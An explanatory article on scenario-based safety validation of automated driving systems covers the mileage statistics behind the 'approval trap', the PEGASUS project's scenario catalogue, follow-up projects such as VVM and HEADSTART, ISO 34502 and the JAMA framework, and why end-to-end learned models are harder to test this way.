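# Scenario-based validation of automated driving and its limits for end-to-end models

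## What is scenario-based validation, and what gap does it fill?

Scenario-based validation is a method for judging whether an automated driving system (ADS) is safe enough for public roads. An ADS is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions (roads, speeds, weather, traffic) called its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers compile a scenario catalogue, an organised collection of traffic situations that the vehicle may meet, such as a car pulling into its lane or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. They then test the complete system in those situations, mostly in simulation and sometimes on a test track or a road. The method relies on the inference that a system that does well on a sufficiently complete catalogue should be acceptably safe throughout its ODD.

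Engineers turned to scenario-based validation because the two more obvious ways to check a vehicle, testing its parts and counting its crashes, leave a gap between them.

### Parts, situations and crash counts

Car makers have always tested parts. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, gives the curtain air bag as an example. Laboratories measure how fast the bag inflates and how well it fills at various temperatures and impacts, and then they crash some cars. That works because engineers know what conditions an air bag will face and can recreate them. Parts of an ADS can be tested this way up to a point. Engineers can measure, for example, what share of pedestrians a camera-based detector finds in a set of labelled images. But if the detector loses a cyclist for a fifth of a second, the effect depends on the planning software.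 Nothing happens if the software keeps the cyclist's last position in memory, but the car may accelerate if the software plans afresh from each image. Testing the detector alone can't reveal this danger, because it arises from how the detector and the planning software work together.

Crash counts measure the outcome people care about, on real roads, without anyone having to list situations first. Waymo, the US robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, separately put the reduction at 68% over about 50 million driverless miles, counting only crashes that a person would typically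 report to the police.

For ordinary crashes, that is strong evidence. But the cars have to drive the miles among the public first, and the result holds only for the conditions in which they drove. Waymo's cities get no appreciable snow, and its human benchmark leaves out freeways. Some samples are also small. IIHS had 64 driverless Waymo crashes to analyze, and in Austin, a small sample put the crash rate 4% above the human one. Other operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

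A scenario test runs the complete system in a situation the engineer chooses. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) contrasts long road tests, in which everything mostly runs normally, with short tests built around critical situations. An engineer can simulate a truck shedding its load in front of the car a thousand times, repair the software, and rerun the same tests. These tests don't show how often trucks shed their loads, or how the car would handle a situation that nobody thought to include. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) treats scenario-based testing as a widely accepted and more efficient substitute for field trials, but reports that researchers still have work to do in identifying the scenario categories needed for a complete risk assessment.

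Regulators can combine several kinds of evidence, as the United Nations framework for assessing automated vehicles (NATM) does. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the NATM procedure, in which assessors pick scenarios that fit the operational design domain (ODD), run them virtually, check the simulation against physical tests, and keep monitoring the vehicles after deployment.

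### How many kilometres would be enough?

Simply driving further before release is impractical because the distance needed to show that fatal events are rare grows as the target rate falls. Suppose these events happen independently at an average rate of r per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without one is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn = −ln(0.05), or about 3. A fleet therefore needs to drive about 3/r kilometres without a fatal event to show at 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a result known as the "rule of three".

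Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which gave a requirement of 275 million miles (about 443 million kilometres). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates nearly the same death rate for 2025, 1.10, in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. At that rate, the requirement is 273 million miles.

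This is the cheapest version of the test, because it allows no deaths at all. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of getting through it. A fleet twice as safe gets through 22% of the time, and for an even chance the fleet has to be more than four times as safe. Kalra and Paddock also worked out what it takes to make stronger claims with an imperfect fleet:

| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
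|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, from a run with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

If the fleet is only 5% safer than human drivers, the mileage needed to show a lower death rate rises to 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years to drive.

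Waymo has now driven enough miles to meet the requirements in the injury and crash columns. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the Google fleet that later became Waymo had 55 cars and about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it does not yet have the mileage for a statistically significant one. Its total of 271 million miles is close to the 273 million given by the rule of three, but it is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the rule applies to a run with no deaths, the national average is a poor benchmark for city streets, and the miles come from many versions of the software.

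German figures are similar. In 2012 Germany had 3,375 fatal accidents over 709 billion kilometres of driving, or one per 210 million kilometres. An ADS with half the fatal accident rate of human drivers would need to drive about 2.1 billion kilometres to have a 50% chance of demonstrating that it is safer than they are, and could expect around five fatal accidents over that distance. Fatal accidents are rarer on motorways, at about one per 662 million kilometres, so the required distance there triples to 6.6 billion kilometres.

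Engineers call this predicament the "approval trap". The manufacturer needs the evidence before release, but only a fleet already on sale could drive the billions of kilometres required to produce it. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) also attributes the trap to the established tests' reliance on a human driver as the backup. For a car with cruise control, testers could try a limited set of situations and reasonably assume that any licensed driver would cope with the rest, but they cannot assume this when the car has no driver.

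Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that this arithmetic leaves out anything already known about the vehicle. Their method, Conservative Bayesian Inference, starts from what an assessor already has reason to believe about the failure rate, guards against optimistic readings of that belief, and then updates it with the road miles. This can reduce the required mileage to a feasible amount, but only if the assessor starts out fairly confident that the failure rate is low. That confidence has to rest on other evidence, such as analysis of the design or tests of the system in chosen situations, so the method relies partly on the kind of evidence that scenario tests supply.

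### Why a software update reopens the question

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a set of templates for structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, on-road testing supports a reliability claim only if the same version of the software did the driving. But developers change their software constantly, and an update that fixes one fault can introduce another.

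*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how many test miles a new version of a vehicle needs when the assessor is unsure that it is as safe as the old one. In its example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. Under the paper's assumptions, this is enough to claim with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the assessor is certain that version B is at least as safe as A, the same claim holds for B without further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million fatality-free miles to support the claim. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed. The paper notes that an assessor might well ask why not discard the old miles and judge B from scratch. The exact figures depend on the paper's deliberately pessimistic way of reasoning.

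Machine learning makes that doubt harder to remove. A colleague can read a change to ordinary code and reason about what else it affects, but retraining a neural network changes a huge number of numerical weights, and nobody can tell what the change does by reading them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that carrying confidence over from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because the models are so hard to explain.

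Waymo pools its releases when it compares itself with human drivers, since splitting the miles by version would reduce statistical power. It says that newer miles make up most of the total, and it assesses the safety of each new release through a separate internal process. This is sensible, but it means that the headline crash figures describe a succession of systems. Waymo drives millions of miles a week. At four million a week, it would need nearly sixteen months with the software frozen to drive the 273 million miles required for a fatality claim. Evidence on injuries would accumulate faster. At the rates Waymo reports, four million miles would produce about three injury crashes, compared with about fifteen at the human benchmark rate. But even a week of such evidence arrives after the new version is in public use, whereas a developer can rerun a catalogue of simulated scenarios before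 each release.

### From a sentence to a test case

Scenario-based validation requires turning a loose description such as "a car cuts in ahead" into something a computer can execute. The standard vocabulary for this comes from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018), which starts from the premise that validation by distance driven is not economically acceptable for higher levels of automation. Menzel and colleagues went through ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in vehicles, to identify what scenarios must provide at each step of development, and found that the requirements conflict. Experts looking for hazards have to discuss scenarios in ordinary language, while a test bench needs a machine-readable file. Engineers writing requirements want ranges of values,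 but a repeatable test needs one exact value for every parameter. Menzel and colleagues therefore proposed describing each scenario at three levels of detail.

A **functional scenario** is a description in words that uses an agreed vocabulary for the things on the road and the relations between them. Menzel and colleagues give the example of a car following a truck round a bend on a two-lane motorway. Another example is a motorway cut-in, in which the vehicle under test, or ego vehicle, drives in the right-hand lane and a slower car moves from the left-hand lane into the space ahead of it. Mühlenstädt and Bause describe this as a neighbouring vehicle becoming the leading vehicle.

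A **logical scenario** replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. It can also include probability distributions, which describe how often each value occurs in real traffic, and conditions that relate parameters to each other. In the truck example, "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. Four parameters mainly describe the cut-in: the ego vehicle's speed, the speed difference between the two cars, the gap between them when the other car enters the lane, and the other car's sideways speed.

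A **concrete scenario** fixes a single value for every parameter. Engineers can run a scenario only when it is this specific. To turn it into a test case, they add the vehicle's expected behaviour and the test equipment.

The ranges and values below are illustrative.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Mild concrete scenario | Severe concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego speed | 80 to 130 km/h | 110 km/h | 120 km/h |
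| Speed difference (other car slower by) | 0 to 40 km/h | 20 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Gap at lane entry | 5 to 80 m | 20 m | 15 m |
| Lateral speed of other car | 0.5 to 2 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s |

In the mild case, the ego vehicle closes on the other car at 5.6 metres per second and would hit it after 3.6 seconds if neither changed speed. Even if the ADS takes one second to react after the car crosses the line, it then has to brake only gently, at about 1 m/s².

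In the severe case, the cars would collide after 1.35 seconds without braking. The same one-second delay leaves less than four metres in which to lose 40 km/h. That would take braking of about 16 m/s², and road tyres allow only about 9 or 10 m/s² on a dry surface. If the other car starts with its side a metre from the line and drifts sideways at 2 m/s, there is half a second of warning before it enters the lane. An ADS that detects the drift immediately can start braking half a second sooner and needs only about 6.5 m/s², which is hard braking but possible. Both cases fit the description "a car cuts in ahead", but almost any system would pass the milder one, while passing the severe one depends on detecting the sideways movement early.

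The obvious difficulty is the number of possible tests, since a continuous range contains unlimited concrete scenarios. Ten values for each of the four parameters already make 10,000 combinations. Adding lane width, curve radius, road friction, lighting and the distance to the car behind, with ten values each, brings the total to a billion. Menzel and colleagues point to established ways of picking representative values, such as testing at the boundaries of a range. They note, however, that these techniques do not establish what a meaningful degree of coverage would be, where coverage is how well the tests represent what the system may meet on the road. The method also depends on having a complete enough list of requirements, but they say in a footnote that, in their opinion, nobody can write a complete set for the higher levels of automation.

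The three levels spread quickly, especially through PEGASUS, the German research project in which Menzel and colleagues took part. Some recent work uses four levels. For example, *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) places an "abstract" level between the functional and logical levels.

### Modular stacks and end-to-end models

All four parameters of the cut-in describe objects, namely the two cars and the distance between them. For a long time, driving software also described the road in terms of objects. In a **modular stack**, engineers divide the driving task into parts and specify each one separately. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar data into a list of objects, such as "car, left lane, 20 metres ahead, moving right at 0.5 m/s". Prediction estimates where each object will go, planning chooses a path, and control works the steering and brakes. Some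 of these parts may be neural networks, but engineers define in advance what the data passed between them means.

The object list that perception passes to the planner suits scenario testing well, because its entries are practically the parameters of the logical scenario. A tester can skip the sensors and feed the planner a made-up list in which a car cuts in at 15 metres. If a test fails, an engineer can check the list to see whether perception missed the car or the planner had the right information and braked too late. There is also some reason to believe that a planner that copes at 14 metres and at 16 metres will cope at 15, since the gap is a number the planner uses.

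An **end-to-end model** is a learned system that turns sensor data into a driving path or control commands, and its developers train it as a whole. They typically use a large amount of recorded driving and adjust the model's weights until its paths resemble those of good drivers. They do not explicitly teach it that traffic consists of vehicles with gaps between them. It may well learn to represent something like a gap, since gaps matter for driving, but the training rewards only the resulting path. Its response to a cut-in may also depend on things that the four parameters leave out, such as the other car's brake lights, the low sun behind it, or the kinds of vehicle that tended to cut in during the recordings.

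Many end-to-end models also produce intermediate outputs, such as boxes around vehicles, a map of the lanes or a forecast of where other cars will go. Developers add them to help with training and to give engineers something to inspect. A tester can use them to check whether the model detected the car that cut in. But a correct box does not prove that the planned path depends on it. The network may compute the box and the path partly separately from the same camera images, in which case one can be right while the other is wrong.

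Scenario-based validation tests a vehicle on each type of traffic situation in a catalogue, such as cut-ins, merges and crossing pedestrians. People define these types, and a trained network may divide traffic differently, so good results on every type may not show that the vehicle is safe.

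## How did the PEGASUS project turn traffic data into tests?

The German research project PEGASUS aimed to define types of traffic situation systematically and to build a complete test method around them. It ran from January 2016 to June 2019. Its 17 partners included the carmakers Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel and Volkswagen, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, the testing company TÜV SÜD and the German Aerospace Center (DLR). DLR and Volkswagen coordinated the work. In a 2018 presentation, the project reported a total budget of about 34.5 million euros. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy paid 16.3 million of that.

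The project partners set out to determine how safe is safe enough and how to verify that a vehicle reaches that level consistently. They worked on a single test object, a "highway chauffeur" at Level 3 of SAE International's automation scale. According to BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, a Level 3 driver may stop watching the road to do other things but must take over when the system asks. The chauffeur drives on motorways at up to 130 km/h, follows traffic through jams, changes lanes and makes emergency manoeuvres. *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing of automated driving functions* (Hungar, 2018) lists joining and leaving the motorway, slippery roads, and heavy rain, snow or fog as outside the chauffeur's task.

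### Requirements and recordings

The method begins with a description of what the function must do. Early drafts of this description contained assumptions that only make sense with a human at the wheel. Speh, Brade and colleagues give several examples in *PEGASUS*, the final report on Bosch's part in the project. One draft had the car recognise a wet road partly from the driver switching on the wipers, but a driver who isn't driving has no reason to do that. Another had the car work out a safe cornering speed by estimating the tyres' grip as it drove, but if it found mid-bend that the grip was too low, it would be too late to slow down. In both cases the partners decided that the car should get the information in advance by radio from the roadside.

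To decide how safe is safe enough, the partners could draw on an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry, which asked for a "positive balance of risks", meaning less harm than human driving causes. *How safe is safe enough?* (Steininger, 2019) treats this as a condition on top of two standards that developers already have to follow, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448. ISO/PAS 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation.

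To compare automated driving with human driving, the project drew on accident databases, simulator studies, test drives and naturalistic driving studies, which record ordinary people on ordinary trips. Speh and colleagues work out what a test based on each source can prove. If a human driver crashed in the original situation, a system that passes the test has done better than that driver, and a system that fails has done no worse. If the driver handled a near miss, a failure counts against the system. Recordings of human driving don't reveal "automation risks", which are situations that people find easy but a machine may not, such as a harmless reflection that the sensors mistake for an obstacle. Engineers have to find these by analysing the system.

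Next, engineers convert the data into a common format, so that the same software can process a test car's sensor log and a reconstructed accident. Suppose a test car doing 110 km/h records the mild cut-in from the previous section, with the other car 20 metres ahead and 20 km/h slower (the cut-in values here are illustrative unless a source is named). The converted data lists each vehicle's position and speed at each moment. The software then computes metrics such as time to collision, here 3.6 seconds, to determine whether the episode is worth keeping.

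The project also had to classify each traffic episode, so it needed a uniform way to describe scenes and a list of scenario types to match them against.

### The six layers of a driving scene

The description that PEGASUS adopted sorts everything in a scene into layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Example from a cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Geometry and topology, such as the number of lanes, their markings and the curvature | Two lanes in a gentle bend |
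| 2. Traffic infrastructure | Barriers, signs, traffic lights | A sign that ends the speed limit just before the cut-in |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks, cones, bollards | Cones that close the left lane and force the other car over |
| 4. Movable objects | Vehicles and people, and how they move | The car that moves in 20 metres ahead at 90 km/h |
| 5. Environment | Weather and light | Rain that makes the road slippery |
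| 6. Digital information | Detailed map data, radio messages from vehicles or the roadside | A message from the other car announcing its lane change |

The model originally had five layers, and Hungar's July 2018 talk still uses that version. Researchers added the sixth for information that a human driver never sees but an automated car may rely on.

The layers can affect one another. Rain, which is in layer 5, changes the friction of the road surface in layer 1. Separating the layers still helps, because an engineer can rerun the same arrangement of vehicles on a different road or in different weather.

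The 2018 presentation gives an example in which the ego vehicle approaches the tail of a traffic jam on a curved three-lane motorway in summer rain. The logical scenario has ten parameters, including a curve radius of 600 to 900 metres, a jam speed of 0 to 30 km/h and a raindrop diameter of 20 to 100 micrometres. Raindrop size affects the sensors more than the tyres. In one concrete scenario drawn from these ranges, the ego vehicle travels at 100 km/h on a curve with a radius of 700 metres, and the jam moves at 30 km/h.

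### Working backwards from the collision

Most of the variety in motorway traffic is in layer 4, because vehicles can move around each other in endless ways. Engineers can list scenario types from experience, but the types tend to overlap or leave gaps, so a recording may fit two types or none. Clustering algorithms can group recordings by similarity, but they miss any type that wasn't recorded. Accident statistics describe how a crash ended but contain little information about the movements that led to it.

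The PEGASUS researchers organised their motorway catalogue around possible collisions. They assumed that the ego vehicle is driving straight ahead at constant speed and that some object, which they called the challenger, will collide with it unless the vehicle reacts. The challenger need not be at fault or even be a vehicle, since a heavy piece of lost cargo poses the same problem. They defined each scenario type by whether the challenger would strike the front, rear or side of the ego vehicle and which of eight positions around the vehicle it started from.

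For a frontal collision, the eight positions reduce to three:

- The challenger starts ahead in the same lane. It is slower than the ego vehicle, or it brakes.
- The challenger starts ahead in another lane and moves across.
- The challenger starts anywhere else. It has to pass the ego vehicle before the two can collide head to tail, so the researchers treat all of these cases as starting alongside. This is the driver who overtakes and then pulls in too early.

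The recorded cut-in belongs to the second type, and would even if the challenger were a motorcycle or a lorry, or if the gap were 60 metres.

Three impact areas and eight starting positions give at most 24 combinations, and this kind of reasoning rules out many of them. The number of types is small because it depends on the geometry of two objects rather than on the amount of data. More recordings would widen the parameter ranges and sharpen the distributions, but they would not add new types of episode in which one object threatens a car driving steadily along a motorway. A list compiled from experience could miss some types.

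Fully describing every vehicle on a motorway would multiply the parameters, so the researchers gave vehicles other than the ego vehicle and the challenger limited roles. An "action constraint" is a vehicle that blocks one of the ego vehicle's escape routes. In one use case in the Bosch report, a motorcyclist cuts in aggressively while another car follows close behind the ego vehicle, so braking hard could cause a rear-end crash. The desired response is to brake early and gently, perhaps moving slightly towards the right edge of the lane. A "dynamic occlusion" is a vehicle that hides the challenger until late. The catalogue can also include the cause of the challenger's behaviour, such as a slow lorry that makes a car pull out, because a good driver would see the lorry and expect the manoeuvre. If a row of cars fills the next lane, engineers can describe the one usable gap instead of every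 car. The researchers left situations with several challengers at once for later work.

The drawback of this economy is that every scenario in the catalogue must include a challenger. The researchers explicitly excluded crashes that involve only one vehicle, such as skidding or leaving the road. For example, an ADS might reach roadworks where the old white lines are still visible beside the temporary yellow ones, follow the wrong set and drive off the road. The collision types don't cover this case because nothing else on the road threatened the ADS.

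The assumption of steady driving leaves a related gap. A car following at a modest distance doesn't threaten an ego vehicle that holds its speed, but it does if the ego vehicle brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. In that case, the ego vehicle itself created the danger. The researchers noted that some unlikely types become more relevant when the ego vehicle brakes or changes lanes, and they left those driving states for further research too.

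### From parameter ranges to test runs

Once software has classified many recordings as cut-ins, the database can hold a logical scenario with a range and a distribution for each parameter. For example, gaps under 10 metres might make up 2% of cases.

Running a test takes more than a list of ranges, because the vehicles also have to move in a plausible order. Hungar divides the cut-in into steps: the other car approaches, crosses the lane marking and completes the manoeuvre. Each step has its own ranges for speeds, distances and duration. The result resembles a small computer program, and Hungar points out that it needs testing and debugging like one.

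The ego vehicle's response can also change the scenario. If the car ahead slows down, one ADS may brake while another changes lanes, which leads to different situations. Hungar therefore writes two logical scenarios and stops a run as soon as the ego vehicle takes the other branch. This keeps the scenarios from overlapping, so the same risk is not counted twice.

Adding pass criteria turns each logical scenario into a logical test case. PEGASUS then divides the work between three settings.

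**Simulation** covers all the logical scenarios. Software varies the parameters automatically, looks for collisions and traces the border between safe and unsafe values. For example, an ADS might react one second after the other car crosses the line and then brake at 9 m/s², about the limit on a dry road. It would collide if the gap were below roughly 7 metres when the other car is 20 km/h slower, 12 metres when it is 30 km/h slower and 18 metres when it is 40 km/h slower. This border is more useful than a pass rate, because engineers can concentrate further runs near it and compare it with the gaps that drivers actually leave.

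On **the proving ground**, engineers run a selection of these cases, along with tests that regulations prescribe. They test the whole car, including its brakes and tyres. Steininger shows a cut-in with the test vehicle, two automated cars that stand in for the surrounding traffic, and a soft target that the test vehicle can hit without serious damage. These runs also check the simulator. When a car cuts in 14 metres ahead, driving 30 km/h slower than the ego vehicle, the simulation above predicts that the gap will shrink to just under two metres. If the real gap shrinks to less than half a metre, the simulated brakes may be building up pressure too quickly, and the simulated border is too optimistic.

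Road tests have no direct link to the logical test cases, because engineers can't make other drivers perform a specific manoeuvre, such as a 14-metre cut-in. Instead, engineers choose the route, weather and time of day and observe what happens. They add unexpected events to the database and can replay them in simulation.

Bosch commissioned researchers in Braunschweig to work out how to assign each test to a setting. Their procedure lists which elements have to be real and which may be simulated, rules out the test benches that don't qualify and picks the cheapest of the rest. They tried it on a simple cut-in. One step requires knowing whether a simulation is accurate enough for the test. The project did not resolve how to judge this, and Speh and colleagues report that no metrics existed for doing so, either for sensor models or for whole simulations.

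### From results to a safety statement

PEGASUS rated each test case in four stages rather than only checking for a crash. It evaluated each stage moment by moment and then combined the results. In one of Steininger's examples, a case passes overall despite failing two of the four stages.

One reason to allow this is that the ego vehicle may have done nothing wrong. Bosch proposed asking whether the ADS caused the danger, by analogy with traffic law. A system can fail to reduce an existing danger, for instance by braking too late. It can also create one directly by pulling into another car's safety distance, or let one develop, for instance by not slowing down in time for the back of a traffic jam. Speh and colleagues found this last kind of fault very hard to judge, because several responses may be reasonable and each driver is guessing what the other will do. The project ran short of time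 and left its successors to develop a causality metric.

To get from single results to a statement about safety, Hungar uses the logic of an insurance calculation. The risk of each hazard is its exposure (how often it occurs) multiplied by the probability that it ends in an accident and by the severity of that accident:

Risk ≈ Σ (exposure × accident probability × severity)

This changes which cut-ins matter most. Suppose a car cuts in 15 metres ahead, driving 40 km/h slower than the car behind it, once in ten million kilometres, and half of these cases end in a collision. A cut-in at 14 metres and 30 km/h slower happens a hundred times as often, but ends in a collision once in a hundred times. The milder cut-in would then cause twice as many collisions. In Hungar's illustration, the risk peaks at a closing speed of about 4 m/s and a gap of about 9 metres, which is small but not the smallest.

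Adding up all the hazards gives a risk chart for the ADS that can be compared with one for human drivers. Hungar's chart for the ADS has an extra segment, "automation error", which covers sensor errors and misinterpretations. For a positive balance, the reductions in risk from cut-ins, lane changes and other hazards have to outweigh this added risk.

### What PEGASUS left undone

Hungar acknowledged that this calculation "would work" only under conditions that did not yet hold. Testing can measure the probability of an accident in a given scenario, but there was little valid data on how often scenarios occur, and models of accident severity were only rough. Engineers also still had to build a reliable simulator and write a complete test specification.

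According to the Bosch report, the working group tried several approaches and concluded that it could not express the chauffeur's safety in a single number. It could not guarantee that the set of scenarios was complete or determine the probability of a concrete scenario, so it could not convert test results into accidents per kilometre.

Better traffic data would not fully solve this, as cut-ins show. An ADS that keeps the legal distance more strictly than people do leaves a larger gap in front of it, and more drivers will probably move into that gap. The ADS would then encounter cut-ins more often than the human drivers in the recordings did. Because the frequency depends partly on the system under test, engineers can't take it directly from a database of human driving.

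A criticality metric applied to recorded traffic will miss automation risks, because these scenarios start out harmless and become dangerous only because of what the ADS does. Speh and colleagues concluded that the method describes known triggers well but finds unknown ones only by luck, when someone happens to select or vary the right scenario. They also warned that if engineers don't identify and resolve such weaknesses, the method could systematically approve systems that carry unacceptable risk. This criticism from one of the project's own partners is the most serious one of the approach in the PEGASUS material.

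The Bosch use cases deliberately leave out misuse and handovers between car and driver, although handing over control is what sets Level 3 apart. They are not presented as complete. Steininger adds that the method does not remove the approval trap, so manufacturers have to keep monitoring an ADS on the road after its launch. He lists cities, higher levels of automation and proof of safety for AI among the remaining work.

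### VVM and HEADSTART

Two German projects took up parts of that list in 2019. SET Level, which ran until 2022, built open tools for simulation. VVM, short for "verification and validation methods", ran until 2023 and moved the work from motorways to cities and from Level 3 vehicles to ones that don't rely on a driver to take over.

The collision-based catalogue is harder to apply in cities, because at a junction the ego vehicle is often turning or slowing down, and the challenger may be a cyclist coming from the side. *From safety argumentation to an assurance framework* (Mosebach, 2022) shows a VVM scenario engine with building blocks for intersections, roundabouts and stretches of motorway. VVM also made analysing the causes of critical traffic situations a core element of its safety argument, according to *Next development step for safety assessment of L4/5 vehicles within PEGASUS-Family*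 (Galbas, 2020).

VVM's other main contribution was a more explicit structure for that argument. Mosebach separates the behaviour that society and the law require, the behaviour that engineers specify, and how the real car behaves in uncontrolled traffic. A car can match its specification and still be unsafe if the specification left out, for example, cyclists who ride against the traffic. Scenario tests in a simulator mostly compare the car with its specification, and provide less evidence that the specification was right.

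HEADSTART, an EU-funded project with 17 partners, tried to merge the national methods. *Common Methodology for Data-Driven Scenario-Based Safety Assurance in the HEADSTART Project* (Wagener, Weißensteiner and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that borrows the PEGASUS layer model and draws on the French MOOVE and Dutch StreetWise projects. The user specifies the ODD, the events the system must detect and the manoeuvres it can perform, and the database returns the logical scenarios that apply. Software combines the parameters into concrete scenarios, discards impossible combinations, such as a lead vehicle that starts behind the car following it, and writes the rest in open file formats that different simulators can read.

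HEADSTART also extended scenarios to cover communication, positioning and cybersecurity. In the cut-in, for example, the ego vehicle's satellite position might be two metres off, placing it in the wrong lane, or an attacker might send a false message that the other car is staying in its lane. The two cars move as before, but the test now includes conditions that the original four parameters did not describe.

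Like PEGASUS, HEADSTART depends on what its databases contain. Wagener and colleagues note that recordings may well miss a pedestrian on a motorway, for example, though a car should be able to handle that situation. They add that automated cars may create situations that don't yet occur on the road. Someone has to add such scenarios by hand or derive them another way, and HEADSTART did not cover that step.

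## How does ISO 34502 decide which scenarios a system must handle?

HEADSTART relied on people to think of the scenarios missing from its databases. Japanese carmakers tried to make that step systematic by listing what can disturb each task any driver has to perform: perceiving the surroundings, deciding on a path and controlling the vehicle. According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), this joint effort became the basis of the international standard ISO 34502.

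### What the standard asks for

The standard, *Road vehicles* (ISO, November 2022), gives guidance on testing an ADS during development. It applies to limited-access highways, such as motorways, and excludes misuse, the interface between the car and its user, and cybersecurity. It therefore does not cover a driver who falls asleep and misses a request to take over.

Developers must apply ISO 34502 together with ISO 21448, the standard on design weaknesses. ISO 34502 adds a procedure for finding the situations that expose those weaknesses. ISO defines a risk factor as a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe, and a critical scenario as any scenario with at least one risk factor. A cut-in can therefore be critical even if the automated driving system handles it easily.

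The developer first states what the tests must show and which range of situations matters for the system, then looks for risk factors in that range and builds critical scenarios from them. Next, the developer picks test scenarios that cover the range, sets their parameter values, assigns each one to a suitable test platform, runs it and evaluates the results.

The acceptance criterion for the tests can be a rate, for example that the perception system outputs a wrongly perceived object less than once in a given number of hours. It can also be a comparison, in which the ADS must prevent every accident that a model of a competent and careful human driver would prevent.

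The Japanese derivation appears only in annexes that ISO labels "informative", so developers may use another method. One annex describes criticality analysis as an alternative, and another describes how to evaluate risk by the positive risk balance that PEGASUS aimed for. The standard prescribes a procedure, and its scenario lists are guidance for carrying it out.

ISO 34502 is part of a series. ISO 34501 (2022) defines the vocabulary, and ISO 34503 (2023) covers how to describe ODDs. ISO 34504 covers categorizing scenarios, and ISO 34505 covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases.

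### Foreseeable and preventable

The comparison with a careful driver comes from a principle that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted in 2019. Within their operating conditions, automated vehicles must not cause any accidents with injuries or deaths that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) turns this into a test method. The association (JAMA) published the first version in 2020 and worked alongside SAKURA, a government-funded research project that collects traffic data. It treats foreseeability and preventability as separate questions, which gives four cases:

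| | Preventable | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | The ADS must avoid the accident | The ADS must reduce the harm |
| **Not foreseeable** | Developers record the event and improve the system | Society deals with the consequences, for instance through insurance |

JAMA tests only the top left case, and any accident there means the system isn't safe enough. This is stricter than the PEGASUS risk balance, in which fewer cut-in crashes could make up for some new sensor errors. It is also easier to apply, because nobody has to estimate accident rates. But a system that passes could still have any number of accidents in the other three cases.

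### Three kinds of disturbance

JAMA argues that engineers can list the ways physics and other road users interfere with driving, even though they can't list every combination of weather, road and traffic.

| Part of the driving task | Disturbance | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Perception disturbance | Dirt on a sensor, low sun, a lorry that hides another vehicle |
| Judging | Traffic disturbance | A car that cuts in or brakes suddenly |
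| Controlling the vehicle | Vehicle-dynamics disturbance | Crosswind, a wet bend, a punctured tyre |

Classifying disturbances by their physical effects helps turn a condition such as rain into a test. Rain has at least two such effects. Drops weaken the signals that reach the sensors, which is a perception disturbance, and water on the road reduces grip, which is a vehicle-dynamics disturbance.

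For perception, engineers make a grid for each type of sensor. The rows list possible causes of trouble, from a badly mounted sensor to the colour of a pedestrian's clothes, and the columns list the physical mechanisms by which the sensor can fail. A radar, for example, may miss a motorcycle beside a lorry because the lorry's much stronger reflection drowns out the motorcycle's. Causes in the same column work through the same mechanism, so engineers can test one in place of the rest if its range of values is wide enough. They test two causes together only if their mechanisms can make each other worse.

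For vehicle control, the framework measures how much of the available tyre grip a situation uses. JAMA considers a loss of control preventable if the situation uses 75% or less. Taking a bend with a radius of 460 metres at 100 km/h requires a sideways acceleration of about 1.7 m/s². On an unbanked wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, that uses about 57% of the grip. The extra grip needed to handle wind and ruts must not push the total above 75%.

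Engineers start with traffic disturbances, then add perception and vehicle-control disturbances to them. A typical test runs a cut-in, then repeats it in heavy rain, and the ADS has to avoid a collision both times.

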